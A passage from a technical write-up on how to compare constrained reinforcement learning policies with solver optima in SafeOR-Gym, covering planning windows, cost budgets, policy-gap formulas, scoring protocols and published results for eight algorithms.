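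A rolling solve gives the full-horizon optimum if every window reaches the end of the episode, because the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from that point on. Shorter windows don't guarantee this. In the factory, a solver with a one-period window makes 20, 30 and 10 units, at a cost of 150. With a two-period window, it makes 20 units in the first period and 40 in the second, when the window includes the last period's demand, and reaches the optimal cost of 110. If a paper used the one-period result as its reference, a policy with a return of −110 would appear to beat the optimum by 40.

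A short window can even cause violations that a full plan avoids. Suppose demand over three periods is 20, 40 and 50 units, and the machine can make at most 40 units per period. A solver with a two-period window makes 20 units in the first period, because the machine can make the next 40 in the second. The last two periods then require 90 units, but the machine can make only 80. Making 30, 40 and 40 units would have met all demand.

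If a rolling planner causes no violations, policies can match its total reward and may be able to exceed it. That reward is still a useful comparison because the planner uses the same forecast as the policy. But if demand is the same in every episode, a policy can learn the demand beyond the forecast window during training and outperform the planner.

In the air separation problem, the planning horizon is five days and the episode lasts seven. On the first day, a five-day rolling solve would leave out the last two days of demand. Towards the end, it would include demand from after the episode, because the forecast data continue past day 7. The resulting plan would incur costs to produce stock for customers on day 8, although scoring stops on day 7.

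The maintenance problem has a 30-day planning horizon but a 31-day episode. Its published optimal reward is −1,221.85, or about −41 a day over 30 days. TRPO-Lagrangian, one of the better algorithms on this problem, scored −1,272.61, about 51 lower. If the optimal reward covers 30 days and TRPO-Lagrangian's score covers 31, the extra day could account for most of the difference. Counting the daily rewards in each total would show whether they cover the same number of days.

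The solver and the environment must also assign the same value to anything left over at the end. The printed rules for grid storage don't require the batteries to hold any particular amount of energy at the end, so the cheapest plan will tend to use up their initial energy. Planning models often require batteries to finish at their initial level because operators need them again the next day. A solver model with that rule would give too low a reference value for this environment, as the final-stock rule did in the factory. To discourage policies from emptying the batteries, the builder should put the rule in both the model and the environment.

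### How a cost budget changes the optimum

Even a solver model that matches the environment exactly gives the optimum only for a cost budget of zero. With a larger budget $d$, a policy may be able to save money by committing some violations. Suppose the factory may leave an average of 10 units of demand unmet per episode. Four plans are enough to find the best policy:

| Production | Units short | Operating cost | Operating cost plus 2.5 per unit short |
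|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 0 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 20, 30, 0 | 10 | 100 | 125 |
| 0, 40, 0 | 20 | 60 | 110 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 | 150 |

A policy that follows one fixed plan must serve at least 50 of the 60 units. One run makes at most 40, so the policy needs two runs, which cost 100. The second plan keeps the operating cost at 100 by skipping the last 10 units, which leaves nothing to store. The best deterministic policy therefore has an operating cost of 100.

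A policy that chooses between plans at random can do better. The third plan turns away the 20 units in period 1, then makes 40 in period 2 and stores 10 of them, for a cost of 50 + 10 = 60. Its shortage is 20 units, twice the budget. If the policy follows this plan in half of all episodes and the plan that costs 110 in the other half, the average shortage is 10 units, which is within the budget, and the average operating cost is (110 + 60)/2 = 85.

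The last column of the table shows that no policy with an average shortage of at most 10 units can have an average operating cost below 85. The column adds an artificial charge of 2.5 for each unit short, and every plan then costs at least 110. With no runs, the total is 150. With one run, at least 20 units go unserved, and making all 40 units is cheapest, at 110. With two runs, cutting production saves at most 10 in storage but adds 2.5 for each missing unit. Three runs cost 150 before any other charge. Any random mixture of plans therefore also costs at least 110 on average. An average shortage of at most 10 units accounts for at most 25 of that, so the average operating cost is at least 85.

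A solver can do the same calculation for a larger deterministic problem. It minimises operating cost plus $\lambda$ times the violation cost, then subtracts $\lambda d$, which gives a lower bound on the operating cost of any policy within the budget. The best such bound is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\big[\text{operating cost} + \lambda \cdot \text{violation cost}\big] - \lambda d\Big).$$

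In the factory, a charge of 2 or 3 gives a bound of 80, and a charge of 2.5 gives 85. For a deterministic planning problem with finitely many plans, the best bound equals the cost of the best randomised policy. If the solver stops early, its proven bound on the inner minimum still gives a valid but weaker bound.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. AlSaqabi credits Beutler and Ross with the general result that, under a single constraint on an average, an optimal policy randomises between two deterministic policies, and a deterministic policy is enough only if one meets the limit exactly. With several constraints, an optimal policy may have to mix more policies. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, under certain conditions, a mixture of $N+1$ policies is enough for $N$ constraints. *Constrained Markov decision processes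 for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a limit of one random action per constraint for episodes of fixed length. The factory has one constraint, and its two plans differ only in period 1. Under both plans, the store is empty when period 2 begins, and the factory makes 40 units in that period and none afterwards.

In AlSaqabi's roadside-unit example, the two deterministic schedules closest to the 1% limit at one intersection made 1.04% and 0.32% of vehicles wait too long. Choosing between them at random, with the first used about 94% of the time, would bring the average to 1%. AlSaqabi considers random schedules unattractive for infrastructure, so the repair step adjusts a deterministic one instead.

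Finding the best deterministic policy within a budget is a separate problem. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) proves that its algorithm either finds one or correctly reports that none exists. Randomising also stops helping under stricter limits. If every factory episode had to stay within 10 missing units, each would need two runs, and the least cost would be 100 again. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that if the limit on expected violations must hold from every point an episode can reach, not only at the start, some deterministic policy is optimal.

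Randomness in the environment can replace randomness in the policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) shows that a deterministic policy can be optimal if the starting state and all later transitions are random and no single outcome has a positive probability. Roughly speaking, the policy can use the last decimals of a random demand figure as a coin toss. A deterministic testbed has no such randomness, so the difference between deterministic and randomized policies can be large there.

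For a budget of 10, the factory therefore has three possible reference rewards: −110 with no shortage, −100 for a deterministic policy and −85 for a randomised one. The right choice also depends on how researchers test the policy, since they often replace its random actions with the average action. For the best randomised policy, the average action in period 1 is 10 units, halfway between 20 and 0. Tested this way, the policy makes 10, 40 and 0 units, which costs 110 and leaves 10 customers unserved. This is worse than the no-shortage plan, which serves everyone at the same cost.

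Ramanujam and colleagues count a policy as feasible if its average violation cost is at most 25, while their solver enforces every constraint strictly. This difference matters if violating a constraint can increase a policy's reward. In single-bus unit commitment, the environment repairs infeasible actions, so a policy gains nothing by requesting them and the zero-violation optimum is still the right reference. In the blending problem, the plant sells off-specification product at full price, so a violation can earn money. Even if one such sale added 100 to the violation cost, a policy could make it in one episode out of four and stay within the limit.

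In the expansion problem, the policy can save money by building too little, but large shortfalls add so much to the violation cost that the budget allows very few of them. One learned policy built almost nothing and had a violation cost of about 689,000. A policy that mixed this behaviour with a violation-free plan could use it in only about one episode in 28,000 and stay within the budget. Smaller shortfalls might use the budget better, and solving the model with a range of charges $\lambda$ would show how much they could save.

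## Scoring a learned policy on reward and violations

A factory policy that serves every customer and earns a reward of −150 falls 40 short of the optimum of −110. Whether 40 is a lot depends on the scale of the problem, so researchers usually divide the shortfall by the optimum.

### The policy gap

Write $R^*$ for the reference optimum and $R$ for the policy's average total reward. The policy gap is

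$$\text{policy gap} = \frac{R^* - R}{|R^*|} .$$

For the factory policy this gives 40/110, or 36%, and for the policy that earned −170 it gives 55%. The formula also works for positive rewards. The textbook reordering rule for SafeOR-Gym's inventory problem earns 10,948.9 against an optimum of 11,265.97, a gap of 2.8%. A negative gap means the policy earned more than the reference.

The absolute value in the denominator matters when rewards are negative. Dividing by −110 instead of 110 would give the first factory policy a gap of −36%, which would wrongly suggest that it beat the optimum. The plain ratio $R/R^*$ is just as easy to misread, because a ratio above 1 means the policy's reward is below the optimum when rewards are negative but above it when they are positive.

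Like the solver gap, the policy gap depends on amounts that no decision can change, and it can become very large when the optimum is near zero. Suppose the factory sells its product at a fixed price. Every policy that serves all customers sells the same 60 units, so the price affects neither the best plan nor the 40 that the first policy wastes. It does change the gap:

| Price per unit | Optimal reward | Policy's reward | Shortfall | Policy gap |
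|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −110 | −150 | 40 | 36% |
| 2 | 10 | −30 | 40 | 400% |
| 5 | 190 | 150 | 40 | 21% |
| 20 | 1,090 | 1,050 | 40 | 3.7% |

At a price of 2 the gap becomes very large, while at a price of 20 the same wasteful policy looks nearly optimal. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024), an analysis of a power-grid scheduling competition, gives a real example. The gaps it studies are mostly under 10%, and often under 1%, when divided by the market surplus, but typically range from 10% to 1,000% when divided by the generators' production cost.

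Some papers use formulas that prevent arbitrarily large gaps. *A General Neural Backbone for Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization via Dual Attention* (2026) divides by the larger of the two absolute values and sets the gap to 1 if the values have opposite signs, so the gap always lies between 0 and 1. But at a price of 2, where the factory's optimum is a small profit, every loss-making policy would have a gap of 1, whether it lost 3 or 300. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) also sets a small minimum for the denominator, which prevents division by zero but has no effect when the optimum is 10.

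It is simpler to publish the absolute shortfall next to the percentage. Where a sensible rule of thumb exists, a second ratio is useful too:

$$\text{share of improvement} = \frac{R - R_{\text{rule}}}{R^* - R_{\text{rule}}} .$$

In the factory, the rule of making each period's demand in that period earns −150. A policy that makes 30, 30 and 0 units earns −120, which improves on the rule by 30 out of a possible 40, or 75%. Revenue adds the same amount to all three rewards, so it cancels out. The ratio is useless if the rule is already close to optimal. It is also unfair if the rule breaks constraints, as simple rules do in many SafeOR-Gym problems.

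### Rewards above the optimum

None of these formulas accounts for violations. The deterministic maintenance environment, in which the policy runs and services three compressors for 31 days, shows why this is a problem. Its reference optimum is −1,221.85. Ramanujam and colleagues trained eight constrained learning algorithms on it and averaged the results over ten test episodes. The policy gaps below are calculated from their figures.

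| Algorithm | Reward | Policy gap | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,272.61 | 4.2% | 19.85 |
| OnCRPO | −1,277.08 | 4.5% | 25.56 |
| CPO | −1,283.96 | 5.1% | 29.59 |
| FOCOPS | −1,142.69 | −6.5% | 616.14 |
| P3O | −1,187.52 | −2.8% | 751.82 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −274.46 | −77.5% | 11,461.29 |
| SAC-PID | −274.46 | −77.5% | 11,461.29 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −1,700.98 | 39.2% | 11,675.99 |

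The two SAC variants earn by far the highest rewards, with an operating cost less than a quarter of the optimal plan's, because they fail to supply the customers. The reward in this environment covers only electricity and outside purchases, while unmet demand adds to the violation cost, so a plant that made and bought nothing would earn the maximum reward of 0. During training, the SAC variants had the highest rates of unmet demand. Their identical scores suggest that both learned the same behaviour.

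Violation cost alone is also a poor guide. The factory policy that runs the machine in every period serves every customer but still wastes 40. A low reward doesn't mean that a policy followed the rules either, since DDPG-Lagrangian had both the highest operating cost and the most violations.

Four of the eight algorithms earned more than the solver's optimum. No policy that obeys every constraint can do that if the reference is right, so such a reward should be treated as a warning. The first thing to check is the violation cost, which explains all four cases here. If it is zero, the reference itself is suspect, because of either a mismatched model or a faulty or unfinished solve. (A cost budget above zero can also let a policy beat the zero-violation optimum legitimately.)

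A reference solution can easily be for a different problem from the one the policy was trained on. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained agents to schedule 51 generators over 72 hours. The benchmark includes a solution for each instance, but those solutions are for a larger system that also has hydropower and storage. Pramita and O'Sullivan therefore got their reference values by solving a separate model with the same generators and rules as their environment. They report that the difference in scope alone can shift the ratio of a policy's cost to the benchmark solution's cost by up to 9%.

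The results also show how much better a policy can look when its score ignores unserved demand. A rule that switches on the cheapest generators first came within 1.6% to 7% of the optimum on operating cost. With a penalty for the electricity it failed to supply, the gap was 10% to 24%.

Taking the absolute value of the gap removes the warning. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2026) measures the absolute difference between a predicted plan's cost and the solver's. FOCOPS would score 6.5% on that measure and look slightly worse than CPO, and the score wouldn't show that its result was on the other side of the optimum. The paper scores violations separately, so its readers could still notice the problem there.

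Even the 4.2% gap for TRPO-Lagrangian is uncertain. The policy's violation cost of 19.85 means that it broke some rules, and obeying them might have widened the gap. But if the reference does leave out one of the episode's 31 days, scaling it up to the full episode would shrink the gap to about 0.8%.

### SafeOR-Gym's scoring protocol

Ramanujam and colleagues don't want to merge reward and violation cost into one fixed number, because that can hide the trade-off between them. They start by keeping only the Pareto-efficient algorithms, those that no other algorithm beats on both counts. They then score the survivors with

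$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C},$$

where $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$ are the reward and the violation cost, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the environment. The weight $\alpha$ expresses a preference: at 0 only violations count, and at 1 only reward does. They calculate the score for 101 evenly spaced weights, and the algorithm that wins at the most weights is the "best-performing" one.

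In the maintenance environment, the Pareto filter removes four algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian beats OnCRPO and CPO on both counts, FOCOPS beats P3O, and everything beats DDPG-Lagrangian. The usual way to rescale is min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest value among the eight algorithms to 0 and the highest to 1. It gives these results:

| Algorithm | Rescaled reward | Rescaled violation cost | Best at weights | Number of weights |
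|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.300 | 0 | 0 to 0.35 | 36 |
| FOCOPS | 0.391 | 0.051 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 25 |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID | 1 | 0.982 | 0.61 to 1 | 40 |

This agrees with the published table, which lists the same four Pareto-efficient algorithms and marks SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID as the best under the protocol, even though both policies mostly don't run the air separation plant.

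Ramanujam and colleagues caution that normalisation can shrink large differences in violations and occasionally favour high-reward methods across a wider range of weights. Here, FOCOPS has 31 times the violation cost of TRPO-Lagrangian, but the normalised difference is only 0.05 because the scale extends to DDPG-Lagrangian's 11,676.

Undoing the normalisation shows what the weights mean. For a given $\alpha$, the score ranks algorithms exactly as a fixed penalty would, with a charge per unit of violation cost of

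$$\lambda = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{C_{\max} - C_{\min}} = 0.122 \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

TRPO-Lagrangian scores highest if the penalty per unit of violation cost is more than 0.218 units of reward, and the SAC variants score highest if it is less than 0.080. A plant manager might have a view on what this penalty should be. The penalty implied by equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$) is 0.122, but that value depends on how the other algorithms performed.

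For the same reason, adding or removing an algorithm that nobody would choose can change which of the others wins at the most weights. Without DDPG-Lagrangian, the SAC variants would win at 48 weights and TRPO-Lagrangian at 29. Suppose a ninth algorithm, the worst of all, were added to the original eight, with DDPG-Lagrangian's violation cost and a reward of −3,000. It would widen the reward scale, and TRPO-Lagrangian would win at 52 weights and the SAC variants at 26.

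The score doesn't use the solver's optimum, even though the benchmark is built around having one. Capping every reward at the optimum would deny a policy credit for money it could only have saved by breaking rules. This would eliminate the SAC variants, but FOCOPS would then win or tie at every weight from 0.33 upwards, with a violation cost almost 25 times the budget. The underlying problem is that the score trades reward against violations at all.

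### "Reasonable optimality"

A separate test in the same paper does use the optimum. Ramanujam and colleagues consider an environment solved to "reasonable optimality" if at least one algorithm gets within 35% of the optimal reward with a violation cost below 25. In the maintenance environment, the reward must therefore be at least about −1,649. Only TRPO-Lagrangian passes. The SAC variants, which did best on the first test, fail this one with violation costs more than 450 times the limit.

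OnCRPO fails with a violation cost of 25.56, just above the threshold of 25, and its reward is within 5 of TRPO-Lagrangian's. Retraining OnCRPO from a different random seed could well change its violation cost by more than 0.56. Reporting only "passed" or "failed" would make the two algorithms look much further apart than they are.

A single limit of 25 is also strict in some SafeOR-Gym environments and lax in others, because the number has no fixed meaning across the suite. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this limit for the Safety Gymnasium robot tasks. Those tasks extend Safety Gym, where the default violation cost is 1 for each unsafe step, so a total of 25 means 25 unsafe steps. In SafeOR-Gym, the same total could mean 25 generators switched off too early in one environment or a few tonnes of missing product in another.

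The 35% limit is generous, and it depends on constants, as the policy gap does. In the factory, it would allow rewards down to −148.5, so the crude rule of running the machine in every period would only just fail. If the product sold for 5 per unit, the limit would be 123.5, and the same rule would pass easily with a reward of 150.

### Feasibility first

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the robotics paper that introduced Safety Gym, uses a simpler ranking in which every agent that fails its constraints is strictly worse than every agent that satisfies them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which fewer violations no longer make a system usefully safer. The constraint's threshold marks that point, and they note that a standard multi-objective comparison has no equivalent. SafeOR-Gym's Pareto filter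 has no such threshold, which is why FOCOPS and the SAC variants pass it.

With a budget of 25, only TRPO-Lagrangian would get a policy gap in the maintenance environment. The rest would be listed by how far they exceed the budget. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learned optimisation methods, goes further by giving every infeasible solution the worst possible gap. That works for ranking finished plans, but it would give OnCRPO the same score as the SAC variants, and someone improving an algorithm needs to know how close it came to meeting the budget.

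Dividing the violation cost by the budget keeps that information. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does this and counts a policy as safe if the result, averaged over episodes, is at most 1. TRPO-Lagrangian would score 0.79, OnCRPO 1.02, FOCOPS 24.6 and the SAC variants 458. These scores don't depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison, and they don't reduce a serious failure to a difference of 0.05.

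When episodes differ, the average excess over budget should be reported alongside the share of episodes that exceed it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both. On a simulated robot called Ant, one method exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and another in 36%, but the average excess across all episodes was about 2.2 for both, so the first method's violations were about twice as large. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, every episode is the same and the average is enough.

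Totals such as 616 or 752 combine different kinds of violation. For the maintenance environment, Ramanujam and colleagues plot five kinds separately during training: services of the wrong length, overdue services, early services, production during a service, and mismatched demand. P3O eventually did about as well as the best algorithms on the first four but never learned to meet demand, and FOCOPS performed similarly. An engineer could address that failure, perhaps by adding a rule that buys the missing product from outside. If the same total came from overdue services, it would mean a risk of breakdowns.

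A combined total can also look acceptable when the failure that matters most is still common. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), two constrained algorithms on the Ant task stayed within their budget for time outside a safe region, but the robot fell at least nine times as often with one and twelve times as often with the other as it did with the paper's own method. Power-system papers already tend to separate violations by type. For example, *LUMINA* (2026) measures power-balance violations and line overloads separately before combining them.

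**A curve over budgets.** Since any single budget is partly arbitrary, researchers can report the best reward within each of a range of budgets. The maintenance results give a rough version:

| Cost budget | Best policy within it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19.85 | None | None |
| 19.85 to 616.13 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,272.61 |
| 616.14 to 11,461.28 | FOCOPS | −1,142.69 |
| 11,461.29 and above | SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-PID | −274.46 |

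This contains the same information as the Pareto filter, but in the environment's units. It doesn't require choosing a weight, and it shows that the SAC variants are an option only for an owner who would accept a violation cost above 11,000. A proper curve would require retraining each algorithm for every budget, because a policy trained for a budget of 25 is little evidence of what the algorithm could achieve with 5 or 100. The plot should also show the solver's optimum for each budget. The retraining limits how many points are practical, but three or four budgets that an operator might realistically set would be enough.

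A single combined score remains defensible if its penalties for violations are based on prices from outside the experiment. *Optimization Learning* (2025) adds such penalties to a plan's cost before computing a signed gap, and bases them on the prices that MISO, a large American grid operator, uses in its operations. In the maintenance problem, the plant can buy missing product from outside, which gives shortages a natural price. If each missing tonne were charged at that price, a policy would save nothing by leaving customers short, up to the daily purchase limit, and most of the SAC variants' apparent advantage would probably disappear. Maintenance violations have no market price, so they would still need a separate limit.

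## How learned policies have compared with solver optima

The maintenance scores come from a larger experiment, in which Ramanujam and colleagues trained the same eight OmniSafe algorithms on every SafeOR-Gym environment with a cost budget of 25. The first version of their paper did not include FOCOPS or the two SAC variants. In a deterministic environment, the ten test episodes behind each score are nearly identical, so the scores measure each trained policy precisely but don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

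### How the eight algorithms handle constraints

TRPO-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian all subtract a charge $\lambda$ per unit of violation cost from the reward, and they adjust the charge during training. If the latest episodes have an average violation cost of $\hat{C}$ and the budget is $d$, the usual adjustment is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big),$$

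where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 25, a policy that averages 45 raises the charge by 0.2. Once the policy is within the budget, the charge falls again. Nobody has to guess the right penalty coefficient in advance.

These algorithms use different learning methods. TRPO-Lagrangian uses trust-region policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update, and learns only from episodes generated by the current policy. DDPG-Lagrangian trains a deterministic policy from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that may come from much older policies. SAC-Lagrangian also uses a replay buffer, but its policy is stochastic and earns a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.

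SAC-PID sets the penalty with a PID controller, a standard method in industrial control. The penalty depends on the current excess over the budget, the accumulated excess, and how fast the excess is changing.

At every update, CPO solves a small optimisation problem to find the largest predicted gain in reward near the current policy that keeps predicted violations within the budget. FOCOPS uses a simpler approximation of this problem that can be solved with a formula. OnCRPO updates the policy to raise the reward while it is within the budget, and only to reduce violations while it isn't. P3O adds a penalty to the objective of PPO, a popular general-purpose algorithm, and keeps increasing the penalty while the policy exceeds the budget.

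### Unit commitment, expansion planning and grid storage

The optimal reward is −197,258 for single-bus unit commitment and −54,173 for grid storage. The table gives the gaps between the learned policies and these optima, calculated from the rewards that Ramanujam and colleagues report.

| Algorithm | Unit commitment: gap | Unit commitment: violation cost | Grid storage: gap | Grid storage: violation cost |
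|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.7% | 9.19 | 66.6% | 0.02 |
| FOCOPS | 11.7% | 0 | 134.4% | 0.03 |
| SAC-PID | 12.5% | 41.68 | 85.3% | 2,122 |
| CPO | 19.9% | 5.56 | 75.7% | 0.02 |
| OnCRPO | 20.1% | 8.55 | 67.2% | 0.02 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 51.2% | 153.06 | 26.8% | 0.03 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 70.9% | 108 | 119.1% | 120,440 |
| P3O | 181.9% | 0 | 105.4% | 0.02 |

In unit commitment, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of −218,334 and FOCOPS −220,312. FOCOPS arguably did better, since its reward was one percentage point lower but it committed no violations. P3O also committed none, but its operating cost was 2.8 times the optimum. Because unmet demand lowers the reward but doesn't count as a violation, P3O may have left customers without power, though the totals don't show whether it did.

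The four-bus version has the same number of generators and hours but adds transmission lines, and the algorithms rank very differently on it. OnCRPO came first with −313,897 and no violations. TRPO-Lagrangian dropped from first place to fifth, with an operating cost 76% higher than OnCRPO's, and FOCOPS dropped from second to seventh. The single-bus results were therefore a poor guide to choosing an algorithm for the four-bus grid, although Ramanujam and colleagues count both versions as solved to reasonable optimality (a gap under 35% with a violation cost below 25).

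The optimal reward for expansion planning is −267.7. OnCRPO earned −298 (a gap of 11.3%), CPO −313 (16.9%) and TRPO-Lagrangian −352 (31.5%), all without violations. DDPG-Lagrangian built almost nothing and earned −19, which is 93% better than the optimum, but it had a violation cost of 689,140.

Grid storage is the clearest example of how a reference optimum is useful. The five algorithms in the first version of the paper scored between −90,266 and −118,704. Ramanujam and colleagues listed the environment as unsolved and suggested that poorly tuned violation costs might be limiting the agents. In the later version, SAC-Lagrangian scored −68,690.5 with almost no violations. Its gap to the optimum was 26.8%, which counts as solved. The original five algorithms have the same scores in both versions, so the environment had not become easier.

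Without the solver's optimum for comparison, −90,000 might have looked like the best possible reward, because three different algorithms ended up near it. The printed equations for this environment contain a sign error. If the code has the same error, policies might be unable to reach the solver's optimum. But the SAC-Lagrangian policy came within 26.8% of it, so this mismatch can explain at most 26.8 percentage points of any other policy's gap.

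No algorithm did well on every problem. SAC-Lagrangian was by far the best in grid storage and among the worst in unit commitment, while the reverse was true of FOCOPS. Among the eight deterministic instances with a known optimum in the paper's first version, TRPO-Lagrangian and OnCRPO each passed the test for reasonable optimality in three, and CPO in two. Small differences in performance could change these counts, since CPO would have passed in two more instances with 20 more units of reward in the inventory problem and a violation cost 5 lower in the maintenance problem.

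### Inventory and two reordering rules

None of the eight inventory policies had any violations in testing, so their rewards are directly comparable. Ramanujam and colleagues also tested two textbook rules. Both use the inventory position, which is normally the stock on hand plus goods on order, minus any backlog. The (r,Q) rule orders a fixed quantity Q whenever the position falls to r or below. The (s,S) rule orders enough to raise the position to S whenever it falls to s or below.

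| Method | Reward | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Solver optimum | 11,265.97 | 0% |
| (r,Q) rule | 10,948.90 | 2.8% |
| (s,S) rule | 7,610.42 | 32.4% |
| OnCRPO | 7,598.66 | 32.6% |
| CPO | 7,303.20 | 35.2% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 7,198.26 | 36.1% |
| SAC-PID | 5,555.74 | 50.7% |
| P3O | 1,499.21 | 86.7% |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | −4,858.26 | 143.1% |
| FOCOPS | −6,434.03 | 157.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | −14,386.99 | 227.7% |

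The 35% limit corresponds to a reward of about 7,323. OnCRPO is above it and CPO is 20 below, so this environment counts as solved only because of OnCRPO. The (r,Q) rule earned 44% more than OnCRPO and requires setting a few numbers rather than training a neural network. "Solved to reasonable optimality" is misleading here, because every learned policy earned much less than a standard rule.

Safety constraints explain little of the gaps here. The algorithms exceeded the limits on order quantities early in training but soon stopped. Once a policy is within its constraint budget, the Lagrangian penalty can fall to zero, and OnCRPO makes only reward updates. The algorithms then act as ordinary learning algorithms managing a supply chain with delays, and most of them do it poorly.

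The rule probably succeeds because it counts goods in transit as if they were in stock, so it doesn't order the same goods twice while waiting for a delivery. The network has to learn this from 20 separate numbers and a demand forecast, and it had only 10 episodes, or 300 daily decisions, to learn from in each training epoch.

The (s,S) rule, however, did no better than OnCRPO. The two reorder rules had the same lower bound of 20 on their reorder points, but their rewards differed by more than 3,300. If Ramanujam and colleagues had tried only the (s,S) rule, the learned policies would have looked competitive with standard practice.

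### Environments that no algorithm solved

The blending problem has an optimal reward of 1,800. Six of the eight policies had rewards between 0 and 0.04. Five of those six had violation costs between 180 and 270, and the sixth, DDPG-Lagrangian, had a violation cost of 32,763. SAC-Lagrangian had the highest reward, 523.75, with a violation cost of 33,597.

A refinery that bought, moved and sold nothing would also earn 0, and it would violate none of the printed rules. Doing nothing would therefore be better than what most of the algorithms learned. That policy isn't easy to find, because the network has to push the output for every flow to the bottom of its range, and the fixed penalty for filling and emptying a blender at the same time doesn't shrink as the flows approach zero.

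In the resource-task and state-task networks, the optimum is 363.78, but every learned policy had a negative reward. The best rewards were −12.16 for TRPO-Lagrangian in the resource-task network and −10.38 for DDPG-Lagrangian in the state-task network. All violation costs were at least 71. The policy gaps range from 103% to 113%, so the plant appears to have produced nothing.

The reward formula suggests otherwise. Let $V$ be the value of all demand at product prices, and $f$ the share of that value the plant delivers. The plant earns the price of what it delivers and pays 1.5 times the price of what it doesn't, so before other costs its reward is

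$$fV - 1.5\,(1-f)\,V = (2.5f - 1.5)\,V .$$

No plan can earn more than $V$, so $V$ is at least 363.78, and a plant that delivered nothing would lose at least 546. To lose only 12.16, a plant must deliver at least 59% of demand by value. Even the worst reward in the two environments, −47.76, requires about 55%. These policies therefore met more than half of demand by value, unless demand is valued differently in the solver's model and the environment. The gap alone does not show this, and reporting the share of demand served next to it would make the result much easier to understand.

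Both SAC variants earned a reward of −14.7 in both networks, although their violation costs ranged from 80 to 83. Action repair could explain this, because it can turn different requests into the same batches, which gives the same reward but different corrections.

In the air separation problem, the rewards were fairly close, from −7,295 to −8,329, but the violation costs ranged from 11,748 for FOCOPS to 28,864 for SAC-Lagrangian. During training, CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian broke the storage limits least often, about 9 times per episode, compared with 16 or 17 for FOCOPS and P3O. In testing, however, CPO's violation cost was 25,563, more than twice that of FOCOPS. CPO's overflows may have been less frequent but much larger. Its policy may also have behaved differently in testing, since Ramanujam and colleagues report a significant difference between CPO's training and test violation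 costs in this environment. They report such differences for several algorithms, most often P3O.

### Testing the explanation for the failures

Ramanujam and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms perform poorly on problems with mixed-integer variables or nonlinear, nonconvex constraints. They attribute the difficulty in the task networks to assigning equipment to tasks and to constraints that link one period to the next. For blending, where rewards and constraint violations fluctuated widely during training, they attribute it to the nonconvexity and the irregular set of feasible actions it creates.

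The results don't fit very well with the plausible explanation that discrete decisions make a problem harder for learned policies. Unit commitment has 120 on/off decisions, expansion planning has whole numbers of generators, and the maintenance problem has yes-or-no service decisions, yet at least one algorithm passed the test in each. All eight algorithms failed on air separation, which has only one on/off choice per hour and otherwise linear rules. The inventory problem has no whole-number decisions, and the best learned policy still fell a third short of the optimum.

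A second possible cause is the cost budget. In all four unsolved environments, no algorithm reduced its violation cost to the budget of 25. If a budget is out of reach, OnCRPO never moves on to raising the reward. The Lagrangian multiplier also keeps growing. With a violation cost stuck at 71 and a step size of 0.01, it rises by 0.46 at every adjustment, until the reward has little effect on training. The poor rewards in the task networks could be a side effect of violations that the policies couldn't avoid. Retraining with a budget of 80 would test this. If rewards rose sharply, the whole-number decisions were not the main obstacle.

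Training time is another possible explanation. Each algorithm trained for 7 to 22 minutes on the task networks, compared with 3.7 to 9.2 hours on single-bus unit commitment. Time is only a rough measure of experience because some simulators are slower than others, but Ramanujam and colleagues describe learning on the task networks as slow for every algorithm. Training ten times as long would take less than four hours per run.

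A researcher can test the whole-number explanation by removing one feature at a time and solving each changed problem for its new optimum. In the task networks, setting the minimum batch sizes to zero would let a policy shrink a batch gradually to nothing, without a separate decision about whether to start it. In the blending problem, giving both inputs the same quality would remove the products of two unknowns, because every mixture would have the same concentration. If policies still earned nothing, the ban on filling and emptying a blender at the same time would be a more likely cause than the nonconvexity.

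A researcher could also use the solver's plan to find out why a learned policy falls short, by first training the network to copy the plan and then continuing with reinforcement learning. If the network can't copy the plan, the problem is probably in the observations or the action interface. If it copies the plan and keeps its high reward during reinforcement learning, the original difficulty was finding good plans. If it starts at the optimum and then gets steadily worse, the learning updates are the likely cause.

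Tuning may also explain some of the gaps. Ramanujam and colleagues say that CPO in particular needs careful tuning to balance reward and feasibility.

### OR-Gym's comparisons from 2020

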